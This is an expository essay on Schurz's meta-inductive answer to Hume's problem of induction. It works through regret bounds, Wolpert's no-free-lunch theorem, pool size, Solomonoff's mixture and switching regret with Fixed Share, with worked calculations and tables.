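He also defends giving the predictors equal starting weights and having the bound cover every sequence equally, though both choices may look arbitrary. Unequal weights would improve the guarantee for some predictors and weaken it for others. Under logarithmic loss, for example, a forecaster who starts with 0.99 on science and 0.01 on astrology can fall at most 0.01 behind science and at most 4.6 behind astrology. With equal weights, she can fall at most 0.69 behind either. She could also accept a looser bound in general to get a tighter one on regular sequences. But she would presumably do so because she thought regular sequences were likelier or more important, and Schurz's argument was supposed to avoid that assumption.

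### How far ahead science must be

A predictor can have the largest weight and still have little influence on the combined forecast. Suppose the pool contains science and 99 rivals, and science has ten times the weight of each rival. Its share of the total weight is 10/109, or about 9 per cent. If science forecasts 1 and all the rivals forecast 0, the meta-inductivist forecasts 0.09, which is almost the opposite of what science predicts. Sterkenburg concludes that the empirical step has to establish more than that science has done best. Science must have done so much better than its rivals that the combined forecast nearly matches its own.

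The weights show how large a lead this requires. If science's total loss is lower than that of each rival by D, its share under exponential weighting is

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−ηD)).

With 100 predictors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.19. A lead of 12 produces the 9 per cent share in the example, while a 95 per cent share requires a lead of about 39, or 0.039 per round. After 10,000 rounds, a lead of 0.012 per round is enough, so the necessary margin per round is modest if the record is long.

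The calculation assumes that all 100 predictors have made numerical forecasts that anyone could score, and for the same 1,000 events. Horoscopes are seldom that precise, and scientists and fortune-tellers tend to answer different questions. Most people would still agree that science has predicted far better. Sterkenburg himself calls the required claim about science's lead strong, "perhaps too strong", and leaves open whether the lead has been that large.

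### Shogenji's challenge

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji doubts that the record favours induction. We can invent a rule that agrees with induction up to today and contradicts it from tomorrow. This rule has the same record as induction, so induction has not done better than every conceivable alternative. Schurz answers that he was comparing methods that people have actually used, such as divination and astrology, and that nobody has used the invented rules. He accepts that these rules pose a serious theoretical problem and proposes a separate solution.

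Shogenji's other example uses fixed lists of forecasts. For 20 rounds of 0s and 1s there are 1,048,576 possible lists, and each could count as a predictor that never learns. After ten rounds, 1,024 of them have a perfect record, and half of those forecast 1 for the next round while half forecast 0. The lists with any other number of mistakes are also evenly divided. A meta-inductivist whose pool consisted of all the lists would therefore forecast 0.5 in every round, whatever the earlier outcomes were.

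Shogenji's own solution is to treat the lists together as one predictor that always forecasts 0.5. Object-induction has clearly done better than that, and he thinks this comparison supports object-induction directly, which would make meta-induction unnecessary. Schurz objects that the comparison can't show in advance that induction is reliable, because on some sequences simple inductive rules are wrong every time, while a constant forecast of 0.5 loses only half a point per round. His preferred answer is that people can only keep track of a limited number of predictors, and a few lists picked at random would almost certainly have much worse records than object-induction, at least where events follow some pattern. If a list did keep being right, people would have good reason to follow it.

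Shogenji also finds meta-induction unlike ordinary reasoning, because people who expect the next raven to be black don't average anything. Schurz concedes this for simple cases. But a patient whose two doctors disagree may well give more weight to one of them, and scientists routinely combine the results of many studies.

These replies make the empirical step depend on which methods people happen to have tried. That is a reasonable basis for choosing between science and astrology, but it doesn't show that induction is better than alternatives nobody has thought of, so Schurz's conclusion is limited to the available methods.

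### From the next forecast to general laws

Even if science is far ahead, the argument supports only its current forecast. Sterkenburg points out that meta-induction favours whichever predictor has the best record at the time, and science could lose its lead. If science is ahead of a rival by 39 and then starts to lose 1 per round while the rival loses nothing, they are level after 39 rounds. We are therefore justified in following science "for now", perhaps for a few more rounds if its lead is large, but not in adopting the inductive method for good. He thinks this would still be an important result. People mostly want to know whether to rely on science today, and he writes that the argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim".

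Schurz separates this objection, which Sterkenburg repeated in a later paper, into two complaints. The first is that new evidence could overturn the justification. Schurz accepts this but notes that the same is true of every scientific theory. The second is that the argument covers only the next event, whereas scientists also believe general claims, such as that a certain proportion of birds can fly. He considers this a real gap and tries to fill it.

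He starts from the fact that using a forecast doesn't require believing it. The best method available may be only slightly better than guessing, and then a sensible person will use it but suspend judgement about whether its forecasts are true. For probabilities, he proposes a principle that connects use to belief. If a person has to act as if she accepted one of the available sets of probabilities, and meta-induction recommends one set as the best, then it is rational for her to believe that set. His reason is that her beliefs should agree with the ones implicit in her actions. Anyone who thinks she may act on a probability without believing it will reject this principle, which the regret bound doesn't prove.

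He wants to justify the general claim of exchangeability. Forecasts are exchangeable if they depend only on how often an event has occurred and not on when. If it rained on two of the first three days, for example, an exchangeable forecaster gives the same probability of rain for the fourth day whichever two days were wet, and the same probability for the hundredth day. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a forecaster reasons as if the event had a fixed but unknown chance of occurring each time, independently of the other times. Believing in exchangeability therefore means believing in a simple statistical law.

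Schurz argues that we may believe events are exchangeable if the meta-inductivist's own forecasts are approximately exchangeable in many different prediction games. The games must include sequences in various orders and forecasts of both near and distant events. She can test methods without waiting thousands of years by using past events, such as ice ages, if nobody used those events to design the methods. The pool must also contain predictors that would reveal a departure from exchangeability. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.1 now but will be 0.9 from 50 rounds ahead. If the pool contains only the straight rule, the meta-inductivist makes the same forecast for near and distant events and never discovers the difference. If it also contains "always unlikely" and "always likely", the first does well on near events and the second on distant ones, so her forecasts come to depend on the distance.

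The pool must also include the straight rule, because that rule finds a constant chance if there is one. Schurz calculates how quickly it outweighs a rival. In his example, the event has a constant chance of 0.7, there are 100 predictors, and the rival's forecast is 0.2 away from the true chance in 40 per cent of rounds and equal to the straight rule's in the rest. He reports that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule's weight is at least 11,638 times the rival's. This figure is too high because a slip in his algebra puts the average extra square loss from a forecast that is wrong by 0.2 at 0.124, when it is 0.04. (A forecast of 0.9 has an average square loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and a forecast of 0.7 has one of 0.21.) With the correct value, the ratio is about 19 after 1,000 rounds and about 16,000 after 10,000, so the straight rule still outweighs the rival but needs roughly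 ten times as long as he claims.

Schurz acknowledges that this method can justify only what he calls weak generalisations, which cover periods over which someone could test the forecasts. "All ravens are black" is an example if it means that ravens will stay black for the next thousand years or so, since a mutation could eventually change their colour. But chemists who say that salt dissolves in water mean that it always will. To justify this stronger claim, he appeals to inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a theory, in this case a law of nature, because it would best explain the evidence. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether such inferences are justified, and he doesn't derive them from meta-induction.

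The regret bound also guarantees little for weak generalisations over long periods, because the record contains too few rounds. A record of 100,000 years contains only 100 successive intervals of 1,000 years.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another objection, to the mathematical step, comes from a no-free-lunch theorem for learning methods that David Wolpert published in 1996. Applied to prediction, it implies that all methods do equally well on average if every possible sequence of outcomes counts equally. The theorem doesn't cover clairvoyants, whose forecasts depend on the future in a way the past doesn't explain. If the theorem is right, it is hard to see how meta-induction could be better than guessing.

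Sequences of three binary digits are enough to show how the theorem works. The table gives the total absolute loss on each of the eight possible sequences. The majority rule forecasts the more common digit so far, or 1 if there is a tie. The hedging forecaster uses Cover's optimal method for two predictors, here "always 0" and "always 1". She forecasts 0.5 for the first digit. For the second, she forecasts 0.75 if the first was 1 and 0.25 if it was 0. For the third, she forecasts the same digit as the first two if they match and 0.5 if they don't.

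| Sequence | Majority rule | "Always 1" | Hedging forecaster | Better of "always 0" and "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 010 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Largest regret | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | – |

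The majority rule learns from the past, unlike "always 1", but both make 1.5 errors on average. Of the sequences that begin with any given past, half continue with 0 and half with 1. A forecast of p loses p if the next outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, so its average loss is 0.5 whatever p is.

The table also shows why the theorem doesn't contradict the regret bound. The theorem concerns the average loss over all sequences, whereas the bound concerns the largest regret on any one of them. All three methods have an average loss of 1.5, and the better constant predictor has an average of 0.75, so their average regret is 0.75 too. They differ in how the regret is distributed. "Always 1" has no regret on four sequences and a regret of 3 on 000. The hedging forecaster has a regret of exactly 0.75 on all eight. Nobody could guarantee less, because the largest regret can't be smaller than the average.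 (The last column is not a method that anyone could have used, since it requires knowing the outcomes in advance.)

Wolpert's theorem also has a stronger version, in which all methods have the same distribution of losses, not just the same average loss. For example, the majority rule and "always 1" each make no errors on one sequence, one error on three, two on three and three on one. The hedging forecaster doesn't fit this pattern. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, explains that the stronger version holds only if every wrong forecast counts as equally bad. This is unreasonable for graded forecasts, because if the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.9 is better than one of 0.1. The weaker version requires only that every forecast has the same total loss when summed over all possible outcomes. Absolute loss meets this condition for yes-or-no events. Square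 loss doesn't, so under it a constant forecast of 0.5 has a lower average loss than a constant forecast of 1.

### The dispute about uniform priors

Counting all sequences equally amounts to adopting the prior, or set of probabilities held before seeing any evidence, for a fair coin. Someone who holds this prior will still give the next digit a probability of one half of being 1 after seeing 999 1s in a row. She is certain from the start that she will learn nothing from experience, so she naturally expects no benefit from a method of learning.

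Schurz replies that the dominance result and Wolpert's theorem can both be true. Meta-induction does better than the methods it dominates on infinitely many endless sequences, but the uniform prior gives these sequences a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the average. He thinks it unreasonable to rule out in advance exactly those worlds in which an intelligent method could succeed.

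The averages change under Laplace's prior, which treats every number of 1s as equally probable, instead of every sequence. With three digits, 000 and 111 then have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each. The majority rule now has an expected loss of 1.17, the hedging forecaster 1.25 and "always 1" still 1.5. Wolpert took Schurz to be recommending this prior, and objected that statistical physics relies on uniform probabilities over patterns, not over frequencies. Schurz denies that he recommends it or any other prior. The regret bound holds under all of them, and a forecaster can include predictors with different priors in her pool and judge them by their records. He also accuses Wolpert of confusing the probability distributions of physics, which describe how systems behave, with priors in the debate about induction, which are degrees of belief held before having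 evidence.

Wolpert argues more directly that his theorem does not depend on a uniform prior, because every method also does equally well on average over all possible priors. Schurz answers that a uniform average over priors assumes a uniform prior over the priors themselves. For three binary digits, a prior assigns each of the eight possible sequences a probability, and these add up to 1. If all such priors count equally, no sequence has an advantage, so each has an average probability of 1/8, which is the uniform prior again.

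Schurz is right about this, but his example doesn't establish it. He considers a single event with an unknown chance p, treats all values of p as equally probable, and calculates an overall probability of one half. That is correct for one event, but for a sequence of independent events with the same unknown chance, the probability of 111 is the average of p³, which is 1/4 rather than 1/8. This is Laplace's prior, under which the majority rule does better than "always 1". So Wolpert's theorem can hold or fail under an even-handed average over priors, depending on which priors one averages. That supports Schurz's wider point, since Wolpert's choice of prior also needs a reason.

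Wolpert also imagines a meta-inductivist competing with an opponent who relies on methods with bad records. For every prior under which the meta-inductivist does well, there is another under which the opponent does equally well. Schurz agrees, but notes that this assumes the meta-inductivist can't see her opponent's forecasts. If she can, he becomes one of the methods she draws on, and on sequences where he does best, her loss rate approaches his.

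### Simulations over all short sequences

The long-run reply is not enough for anyone who makes a finite number of forecasts. Every finite sequence has a nonzero probability under the uniform prior, and on many such sequences the meta-inductivist does slightly worse than the best predictor. For the finite case, Schurz argues that a good method should succeed where events are regular and avoid heavy losses where they aren't. As evidence that meta-induction does both, he cites computer simulations that he and Paul Thorn published in 2022.

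They ran several methods on all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 binary digits. The pool contained a majority rule, an anti-majority rule that forecasts the opposite, and a cautious predictor that always forecasts 0.5. The first two forecast 0.5 when there is a tie. Exponential weighting, Schurz's earlier method and follow the leader each combined the three. Under absolute loss every method had an average total loss of 10, as Wolpert's theorem requires, but the losses varied from sequence to sequence in very different ways. Two sequences are simple enough to calculate by hand, using Schurz's learning rate:

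| | Twenty 1s | 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.5 | 15 |
| Anti-majority rule | 19.5 | 5 |
| Always 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential weighting | 1.6 | 6.4 |

Exponential weighting comes second on both. Since its average is 10, it must lose more than 10 on other sequences, but Schurz and Thorn found that it seldom fell far behind the cautious predictor. They also found a trade-off between the two regret-based methods. Schurz's earlier method drops poor predictors at once and gains more from very regular sequences, while exponential weighting drops them gradually and is better at avoiding large losses.

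They also simulated 20-round games in which each outcome was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Wolpert's theorem doesn't apply to these, so the averages can differ even if all sequences count equally. Under absolute loss, forecasting the average of past outcomes lost 6.0 in total, compared with 9.8 for a rule that forecasts 0 or 1, whichever is further from that average. The results for square loss, converted here from their success scores, were as follows:

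| Method | Average total square loss |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 2.13 |
| Exponential weighting | 2.22 |
| Schurz's earlier method | 2.45 |
| Follow the leader | 2.50 |
| Average of past outcomes | 2.51 |
| One minus that average | 2.51 |
| 0 or 1, whichever is further from that average | 6.88 |

The best-performing predictor never learns, and forecasting the past average does no better than forecasting its opposite. We should expect both results under a prior that makes the past irrelevant to the future. Exponential weighting does well here mainly because it gives a lot of weight to the cautious predictor, so its position in the table is evidence of caution rather than successful learning.

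Learning improves predictions when the prior favours regular sequences. Under Laplace's prior, with binary digits, the majority rule did best on average for absolute loss, with the meta-inductive methods close behind, and exponential weighting did best for square loss. Schurz and Thorn also tested a weaker bias towards regular sequences. A uniform prior over sequences makes ten 1s in 20 rounds 184,756 times as probable as none. They reduced this ratio to its fourth root, 20.7, and treated the other frequencies in the same way. Exponential weighting again did best for square loss, narrowly beating the constant forecast of 0.5.

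The simulations therefore don't prove that meta-induction is better on average without any assumption about the world. Under the uniform prior, it has no average advantage with absolute loss and is slightly worse than always saying 0.5 with square loss. It does limit regret without assuming a prior, but whether that is a good enough reason to adopt it is still in dispute. Someone certain of the uniform prior has no reason to care about this limit, but someone unsure of the prior has a better reason to adopt meta-induction, at least under absolute loss. She loses nothing on average if the prior is right, and may gain a great deal if it is wrong. Wolpert can answer that the prior may be wrong in the other direction, in a world where learning from the past makes predictions worse. Schurz's guarantee protects her there as well, but only if her pool includes a predictor that does well in such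 a world.

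## Which predictors does the guarantee cover?

The regret bound compares a forecaster only with the predictors in her pool. Suppose all ten of her predictors lose about 0.4 per round, while a method outside the pool loses 0.1. Her regret may be zero even though she loses about 0.3 more per round than that method does. Sterkenburg therefore defines optimality relative to a pool, and he left the question of which pool Schurz's argument needs to a later paper.

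### What a predictor has to reveal

Exponential weighting needs each predictor's forecast before the forecaster announces her own, and the predictor's loss once the outcome appears. An investment fund that publishes its results every December but keeps its current forecasts secret is therefore inaccessible, however good it is. An astrologer whose forecasts are too vague to score is also inaccessible. A trained model that nobody can interpret is accessible if it issues a forecast in each round.

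Schurz defends the restriction to accessible methods by arguing that methods the forecaster can't access are irrelevant to her. This is right about today's forecast, since she can't follow advice she can't get. It is less convincing about how she should spend her time, because looking for a new predictor might help her more than carefully weighting the ones she has. Schurz agrees that improving the pool is always reasonable, but the bound doesn't show how to do it.

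Access can also be partial. For example, patients usually learn how the treatment they chose turned out, but not how the one they rejected would have done. Ortner describes methods for such cases, which sometimes try options with poor records to gather more data on them. The standard method guarantees regret of order √(nK ln K). This is larger than the regret under full access by a factor of about √K, which is roughly three for ten predictors and a thousand for a million.

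### The price of a larger pool

With full access and a known number of rounds, the regret rate is at most √(ln K / 2n). Large pools are surprisingly cheap under this formula:

| Predictors in the pool | Maximum regret rate after 1,000 rounds | Rounds needed to bring it down to 0.034 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.034 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.083 | 6,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.339 | 100,000 |
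| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.589 | – |

Going from ten predictors to a million makes the pool 100,000 times as large but the bound only about 2.4 times as large.

The last row covers the pool of every possible list of 1,000 binary forecasts, like the 20-round lists in Shogenji's example. Here ln K = n ln 2, so the bound is √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.589, for any number of rounds. This is a weaker guarantee than a forecaster gets by always saying 0.5, which keeps her regret rate at or below 0.5. Schurz's bound for an unknown number of rounds is 1.47, which is more than the largest possible loss.

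One of the lists is always perfect, so the forecaster's regret equals her total loss. Every method loses an average of 0.5 per round over all binary sequences, so even a better proof could not guarantee regret below 0.5 per round.

The number of names in a pool can overstate how many different predictors it contains. If 100,000 of a million predictors are copies of the best one, the final sum of the weights is at least 100,000 times the best predictor's weight. The proof then yields a bound with ln 10 in place of ln 1,000,000. Chernov and Vovk (2018), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, call 1/ε the effective number of predictors, where ε is the fraction of the pool that does at least as well as the benchmark. With exponential weighting, the forecaster would have to guess ε to set her learning rate. Their method avoids this. Its total loss exceeds that of the top fraction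 ε by at most

2√(n ln(1/ε)) + 7√n

for every ε at once, and K doesn't appear at all. The constants are large, however. After 1,000 rounds with ε = 1/10, the bound is 317, compared with 34 for exponential weighting with the right learning rate. Copies of a bad predictor don't bring any saving either, because a single good predictor among a million still has an ε of one in a million.

### Infinite pools

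The philosopher Eckhart Arnold argued in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?* (2010) that meta-induction no longer works when the forecaster faces infinitely many predictors. He therefore doubted that it could fully solve the problem of induction.

The difficulty arises even with a countably infinite pool, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the pool contains, for each finite list of binary digits, a predictor that predicts those digits in order and then 0 forever. Suppose also that each outcome goes against the forecaster, as in Schurz's argument for dominance, so that her loss is at least 0.5 in every round. After every round, some predictor has a perfect record, because the outcomes so far form one of the lists. Her regret rate, measured against whichever predictor is best at the time, therefore never falls below 0.5.

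One answer is that the guarantee covers the predictors whose forecasts are accessible. At any date, a person or a computer can have consulted only finitely many predictors.

### Pools that keep growing

This answer leaves a gap, because people keep inventing new methods. A list of weather forecasting methods drawn up in 1900 would not include computer simulations of the atmosphere. In *The Metainductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019), Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. A theorem about a fixed pool covers only the predictors present in the first round, but the forecaster wants to know whether to rely on science given the rivals that exist now, and will face the same question again as new ones are added.

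Schurz replied to both critics in *Meta-Induction Over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2021). His theorem extends optimality to pools that grow without limit, provided the number of predictors grows more slowly than exponentially. If K(n) is the number of predictors by round n, the bound becomes √(ln K(n) / 2n), which falls to zero only if (ln K(n))/n does. A pool of n² predictors easily meets this condition. It has a million predictors after 1,000 rounds, when the bound is 0.083, and a trillion after a million rounds, when the bound is 0.004.

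In one summary of the theorem, Schurz instead states the condition as K(n)/eⁿ → 0, which is too weak. If K(n) = 2ⁿ, K(n)/eⁿ goes to zero because 2 is less than e, but (ln K(n))/n stays at 0.69. The summary's condition would therefore allow the pool of all binary lists, for which no method can guarantee a regret rate below 0.5.

Exponential growth does less harm if it is slow. Suppose that each round is a day and the number of weather models doubles every year. The bound then settles at about 0.031 rather than falling to zero, so the forecaster is at most slightly behind the best model. Sterkenburg's objection is therefore much less serious for methods that people have to build than for methods that anyone can define in a sentence.

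### Unequal starting weights

A forecaster can also handle an infinite list of predictors by giving them unequal starting weights, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. For example, if predictor k starts with a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

The proof of the regret bound changes in one place. If a predictor starts with weight w, the final sum of the weights is at least w × e^(−η × its total loss), and the initial sum is 1 instead of K. The regret against that predictor is therefore at most

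ln(1/w)/η + ηn/8.

If all K predictors start with weight 1/K, this is the original bound. With the unequal weights, ln(1/w) is 0.69 for the first predictor and 13.8 for the thousandth. These are the same guarantees they would have in equally weighted pools of two and about a million predictors, respectively.

If the learning rate falls over time in a suitable way, the forecaster's regret rate against every predictor on the list falls to zero or below. This is compatible with Arnold's objection, because for each predictor there is a round after which her regret rate against it stays small, but no single round works for them all. In the pool of finite lists, there are 2ⁿ lists of length n, so at least one of the matching predictors starts with a weight of 1/2ⁿ or less. For that predictor, ln(1/w) is at least n ln 2, and the bound is vacuous in round n.

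The forecaster also has to decide the order of the list, and the regret bound gives no reason to put science first and astrology thousandth.

### Solomonoff's mixture and Putnam's diagonal argument

The most ambitious list would contain every predictor that a computer program could run. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a method in 1964. Each program is a finite string of bits, so the list is countable, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The programming language must not allow one program to be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. Under logarithmic loss, the regret against a program is then at most ℓ ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit, after any number of rounds. Always saying 0.5 also loses about 0.69 per round, so the guarantee against a 1,000-bit program allows the forecaster's total loss to exceed the program's by as much as she would lose in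 1,000 rounds of saying 0.5.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the method as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. Rathmanner and Hutter think one can argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". But program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which a very strange predictor has a very short program.

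A more basic obstacle is that no computable predictor can do nearly as well as every other computable predictor on all sequences. This follows from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor M, each outcome can be chosen, based on M's forecast, so that M loses at least 0.5 in every round. A program can compute this sequence by running M, so another computable predictor forecasts every outcome correctly.

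If Solomonoff's mixture were computable, the argument would apply to it, and a program on the mixture's own list would beat it, which the regret bound rules out. So the mixture can't be computable. One reason is that many programs get stuck and never produce a forecast, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. In 1970, Leonid Levin gave a more precise definition of the mixture that includes programs that may get stuck. A computer can approach from below the probabilities this mixture gives to sequences, but can't tell how close it has come.

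Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this definition avoids Putnam's argument in one respect but not in another. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), he presents the approach as an attempt to define a universal predictor that, roughly, covers every predictor that is computable in some suitable sense and is itself computable in that sense. A generalised form of Putnam's argument shows that the approach can't meet both requirements.

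Schurz avoids this result by claiming optimality only among accessible methods. A forecaster with a finite pool of programs can run her own policy, and the program that beats it isn't in the pool. Adding that program changes her policy, and a different program then beats the new one, so the pool is never complete, however many programs she adds.

### Predictors that reverse on a chosen date

Some predictors are easy to invent and have excellent records from the start. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims disagree about emeralds that nobody has examined by then. The invented rule in Shogenji's challenge likewise agrees with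 induction until its date and contradicts it afterwards.

If a pool contains only induction and one such predictor, and both have been right every time, the meta-inductivist predicts 0.5 on the day of the reversal. Adding predictors with other reversal dates can help her. Suppose induction predicts 1 in every round and is always right, and the pool also contains 1,000 predictors, one reversing in each round from 1 to 1,000. The regret bound for these 1,001 predictors after 1,000 rounds is only 0.059. In round 501, 499 of the reversing predictors still agree with induction, one has just reversed, and most of the others have lost nearly all their weight, so the meta-inductivist predicts 0.99.

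In round 1,000, however, she says 0.17. No predictor in the pool has a later reversal date, so only induction disagrees with the predictor that has just reversed and the several that reversed recently and still have much of their weight. If the pool had contained dates up to round 2,000, she would have said more than 0.99 in the same round with the same learning rate. Her forecast depends on how many predictors with future dates somebody happened to put in the pool.

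Schurz answers by replacing the dated predictors in the pool with two others, induction and counter-induction. These two are enough because a predictor of Goodman's kind follows induction until its date and counter-induction afterwards. Schurz then relies on methods that have low regret even against a sequence of predictors, provided the sequence seldom switches. Where events are regular, counter-induction has a bad record and gets little weight unless the events reverse.

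This protects the forecaster if the reversal comes, but it doesn't fully explain why she should expect induction to be right tomorrow. Someone could start instead with a reversing predictor and its exact opposite. Induction would then be the method that switches, because it matches the reversing predictor until the reversal date and its opposite afterwards. Before that date, the reversing predictor has the better record, so meta-induction would favour its forecast of a reversal. The regret bound holds for either pair, so the forecaster needs some other reason to prefer the usual one.

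Goodman's trick fails against meta-induction itself. Consider a policy that follows the predictors with the best records until some date and those with the worst records afterward. Until that date, its record matches meta-induction's. But on a sequence where one predictor is always right and another is always wrong, the policy loses 1 in every round after the date, so its regret rate approaches 1. The case for meta-induction rests on a proof that holds for all sequences, not on its past record, and no such proof is possible for the reversing policy.

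### Newcomers with no record

When a predictor joins late, the forecaster has to decide what loss to assign it for the rounds it missed. Suppose that in the pool of ten predictors, with a learning rate of 0.136, the best has lost 100 after 500 rounds. If a newcomer starts with a total loss of zero, it immediately gets more than 99.99 per cent of the weight without having forecast anything. If it starts with a loss of 500, the largest possible, it will probably have no influence for the rest of the game.

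A neutral way to handle a predictor that joins late is to credit it with the forecaster's own losses for the rounds it missed. Her regret against it is then zero when it joins, and the proof works as it would for a pool of eleven. By round 1,000, she can have lost at most about 35 more than the newcomer since it joined. That is 0.07 per round if it joined after round 500, but 0.35 per round if it joined after round 900, which is hardly a guarantee. She could reduce the 0.35 to 0.11 by restarting in round 901 with equal weights, but she would discard 900 rounds of records on the original ten.

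The low learning rate also limits what a newcomer can gain from a lucky start. Among 1,000 newcomers that predict by tossing a coin, about one will be right in all of its first ten rounds. If the forecaster loses 0.3 in each of those rounds, the lucky newcomer ends up with only 1.5 times the weight it would have had if it had kept matching the forecaster's losses.

If a newcomer is a computer program, anyone can run it on old data, which may make its record seem longer. The results are informative if its designers didn't use the old outcomes to build it, which is the condition Schurz sets for testing methods on ice ages. A model trained on those outcomes may reproduce them without being able to forecast new ones.

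Providers sometimes replace a model but keep its name. The regret bound still covers the predictor listed under that name, since it doesn't require a predictor to work the same way in every round. But if the forecaster treats both versions as one predictor, the new version starts with the old one's weight. If the new version is worse, she may need many rounds to reduce that weight at a low learning rate. If she enters it as a newcomer instead, its score starts equal to hers.

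## What does the guarantee secure when the world changes?

The regret bound still holds when the world changes, but it only limits how far the forecaster falls behind the best single predictor in her pool. Its value after a change depends on whether any predictor still does well, and on whether she sees the outcomes she needs to identify that predictor.

### When every predictor fails together

Suppose ten models, all trained on the same five years of admissions, forecast each day whether a hospital's emergency department will be overcrowded. For 500 days, each model loses about 0.1 per day. Then a clinic opens nearby and the overcrowding stops, but the models keep forecasting it and lose about 0.8 per day for the next 500 days. Over the 1,000 days, each model loses about 450. The forecaster loses at most about 484, so her regret rate is at most 0.034. That limit would be the same if the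 clinic had never opened.

Better weighting wouldn't help her, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. If all ten models give overcrowding a probability of at least 0.8 on a quiet day, so does she. The risk wasn't visible in their records either. Models that learned the same pattern from the same data are right for the same reason, so ten good records may be little more informative than one.

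A predictor that always says 0.5 would help after the clinic opens, since it then loses 0.3 less per day than the models. But it lost 250 in the first 500 days, while the models lost 50, so it starts 200 behind and takes 667 days to catch up. Until then, exponential weighting gives the models more weight.

### When the best predictor changes

A long record causes the same delay when one good predictor replaces another. In a pool of ten predictors, suppose A is perfect for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and B for the last 500, while every other forecast has an absolute loss of 1. At the learning rate recommended for this pool, 0.136, the forecaster loses about 17 in the first half. She loses about 495 in the second half, because B's total loss stays above A's until the last round. Her regret is only about 13, since A and B each lose 500 in total.

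The best single predictor is a weak standard here because it does no better than always saying 0.5. Ortner notes the same problem for choices that earn rewards, where regret means little if every fixed option earns little. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a more demanding standard, which divides the rounds into segments and compares the forecaster with the best predictor in each. In the example, a sequence that follows A and then B loses nothing, so the forecaster is about 513 behind.

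Switching regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the smallest total loss of any sequence of predictors that switches at most s times. With s = 0, it is ordinary regret. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) claims that a forecaster who tracks the changes well may still have a large ordinary regret. This is a mistake, because the best switching sequence never loses more than the best single predictor, so a forecaster's ordinary regret can't be larger than their switching regret.

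The price of the stronger standard comes from the number of sequences. György, Linder and Lugosi (2012), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, count them by adding up, for each number of switches j from 0 to s, the product of

- the K choices of first predictor,
- the ways to choose j switching times among n − 1, and
- the K − 1 choices of a new predictor at each switch.

For K = 10, n = 1,000 and s = 5, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁸, or e⁴³. If the forecaster treated each sequence as a predictor, the ordinary bound would apply with 43 in place of ln K, so her regret rate would be at most √(43/2,000), or 0.147. The same calculation for other values of s gives:

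| Switches allowed | Maximum regret rate after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.147 |
| 20 | 0.266 |
| 100 | 0.521 |

With five switches in total, she would need about 26,000 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.034. With 100 switches in 1,000 rounds, the guarantee is weaker than the one she gets by always predicting 0.5. No method can guarantee to match the best sequence of predictors if switching is unlimited. If the pool contains "always 0" and "always 1", some sequence of the two is right in every round, whatever the outcomes.

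### Fixed Share

Updating 5 × 10¹⁸ weights is impossible in practice, but Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed Share method achieves almost the same bound with ten. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) analyses a version that adds one step to each round of exponential weighting. After the losses have changed the weights, the forecaster takes a fraction α of every predictor's share of the total weight and divides what it has taken equally among all K predictors. This keeps every share at α/K or above, so a predictor with a terrible record can recover quickly. If α = 5/999, for instance, no share falls below about 0.0005. With a learning rate of 0.60, which suits this α, B has more than half the weight 11 rounds after the change in the example. The forecaster's total loss is about 25, compared with 513 under exponential weighting.

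The method is equivalent to exponential weighting over all sequences of predictors with unequal starting weights. A sequence's starting weight is 1/K, multiplied by α/K for each switch and by at least 1 − α for each round without one. As with any unequal starting weights, the regret against a sequence with weight w is at most ln(1/w)/η + ηn/8, which gives

switching regret ≤ [ln K + s ln(K/α) + (n − 1 − s) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηn/8.

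With ten predictors, 1,000 rounds and five switches, the three terms in the brackets are 2.3, 38.0 and 5.0. The bound is about 150, or 0.150 per round, barely more than the 0.147 for the full list of sequences. Each switch contributes 7.6 to the second term, of which 2.3 comes from not knowing which predictor will take over and 5.3 from not knowing when.

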